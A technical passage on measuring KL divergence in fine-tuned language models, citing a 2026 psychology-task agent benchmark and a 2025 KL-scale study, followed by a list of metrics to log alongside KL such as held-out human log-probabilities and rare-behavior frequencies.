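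Two measures of humanlike behavior can also disagree. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) tests language model agents in interactive psychology tasks and compares them with a network trained on human choices. Its scores include the probability the network gives to the agent's choices and the agent's KL from the network. In the best setup, the probability improved considerably, while the KL changed less. Most of the improvement came from more predictable choices, since an agent that repeats itself can receive a high probability without varying its behavior as people do.

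*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports a median KL of 0.40 bits per byte of text between fine-tuned models and their base models, compared with 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type and 2.2 for pairs of different types. Fine-tuned models are therefore usually closer to their base model than to other models, but two models can be close to each other and equally far from humanlike behavior.

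### What to log alongside KL

- The log probability of held-out human responses under the policy, the reference and the pretrained model. The differences estimate how forward KL from people has changed, including during SFT. A MAUVE score on the policy's own samples adds a check on text that people wouldn't write.
- The KL from the pretrained model as well as from the reference, so that a small number doesn't conceal what fine-tuning changed.
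- The frequency of specific unwanted behaviors. Finding at least one example of a behavior that occurs in 1% of responses takes about 300 samples for a 95% chance of success. For one in 10,000, it takes about 30,000.
- The KL for each type of prompt and each position in the response, with the highest values as well as the averages.
- For agents, the KL over the whole task and how often the policy reaches important states, such as deleting a file or ending a conversation early.
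- People's judgments of whether responses read as if a person wrote them, collected separately from judgments of which response is better.
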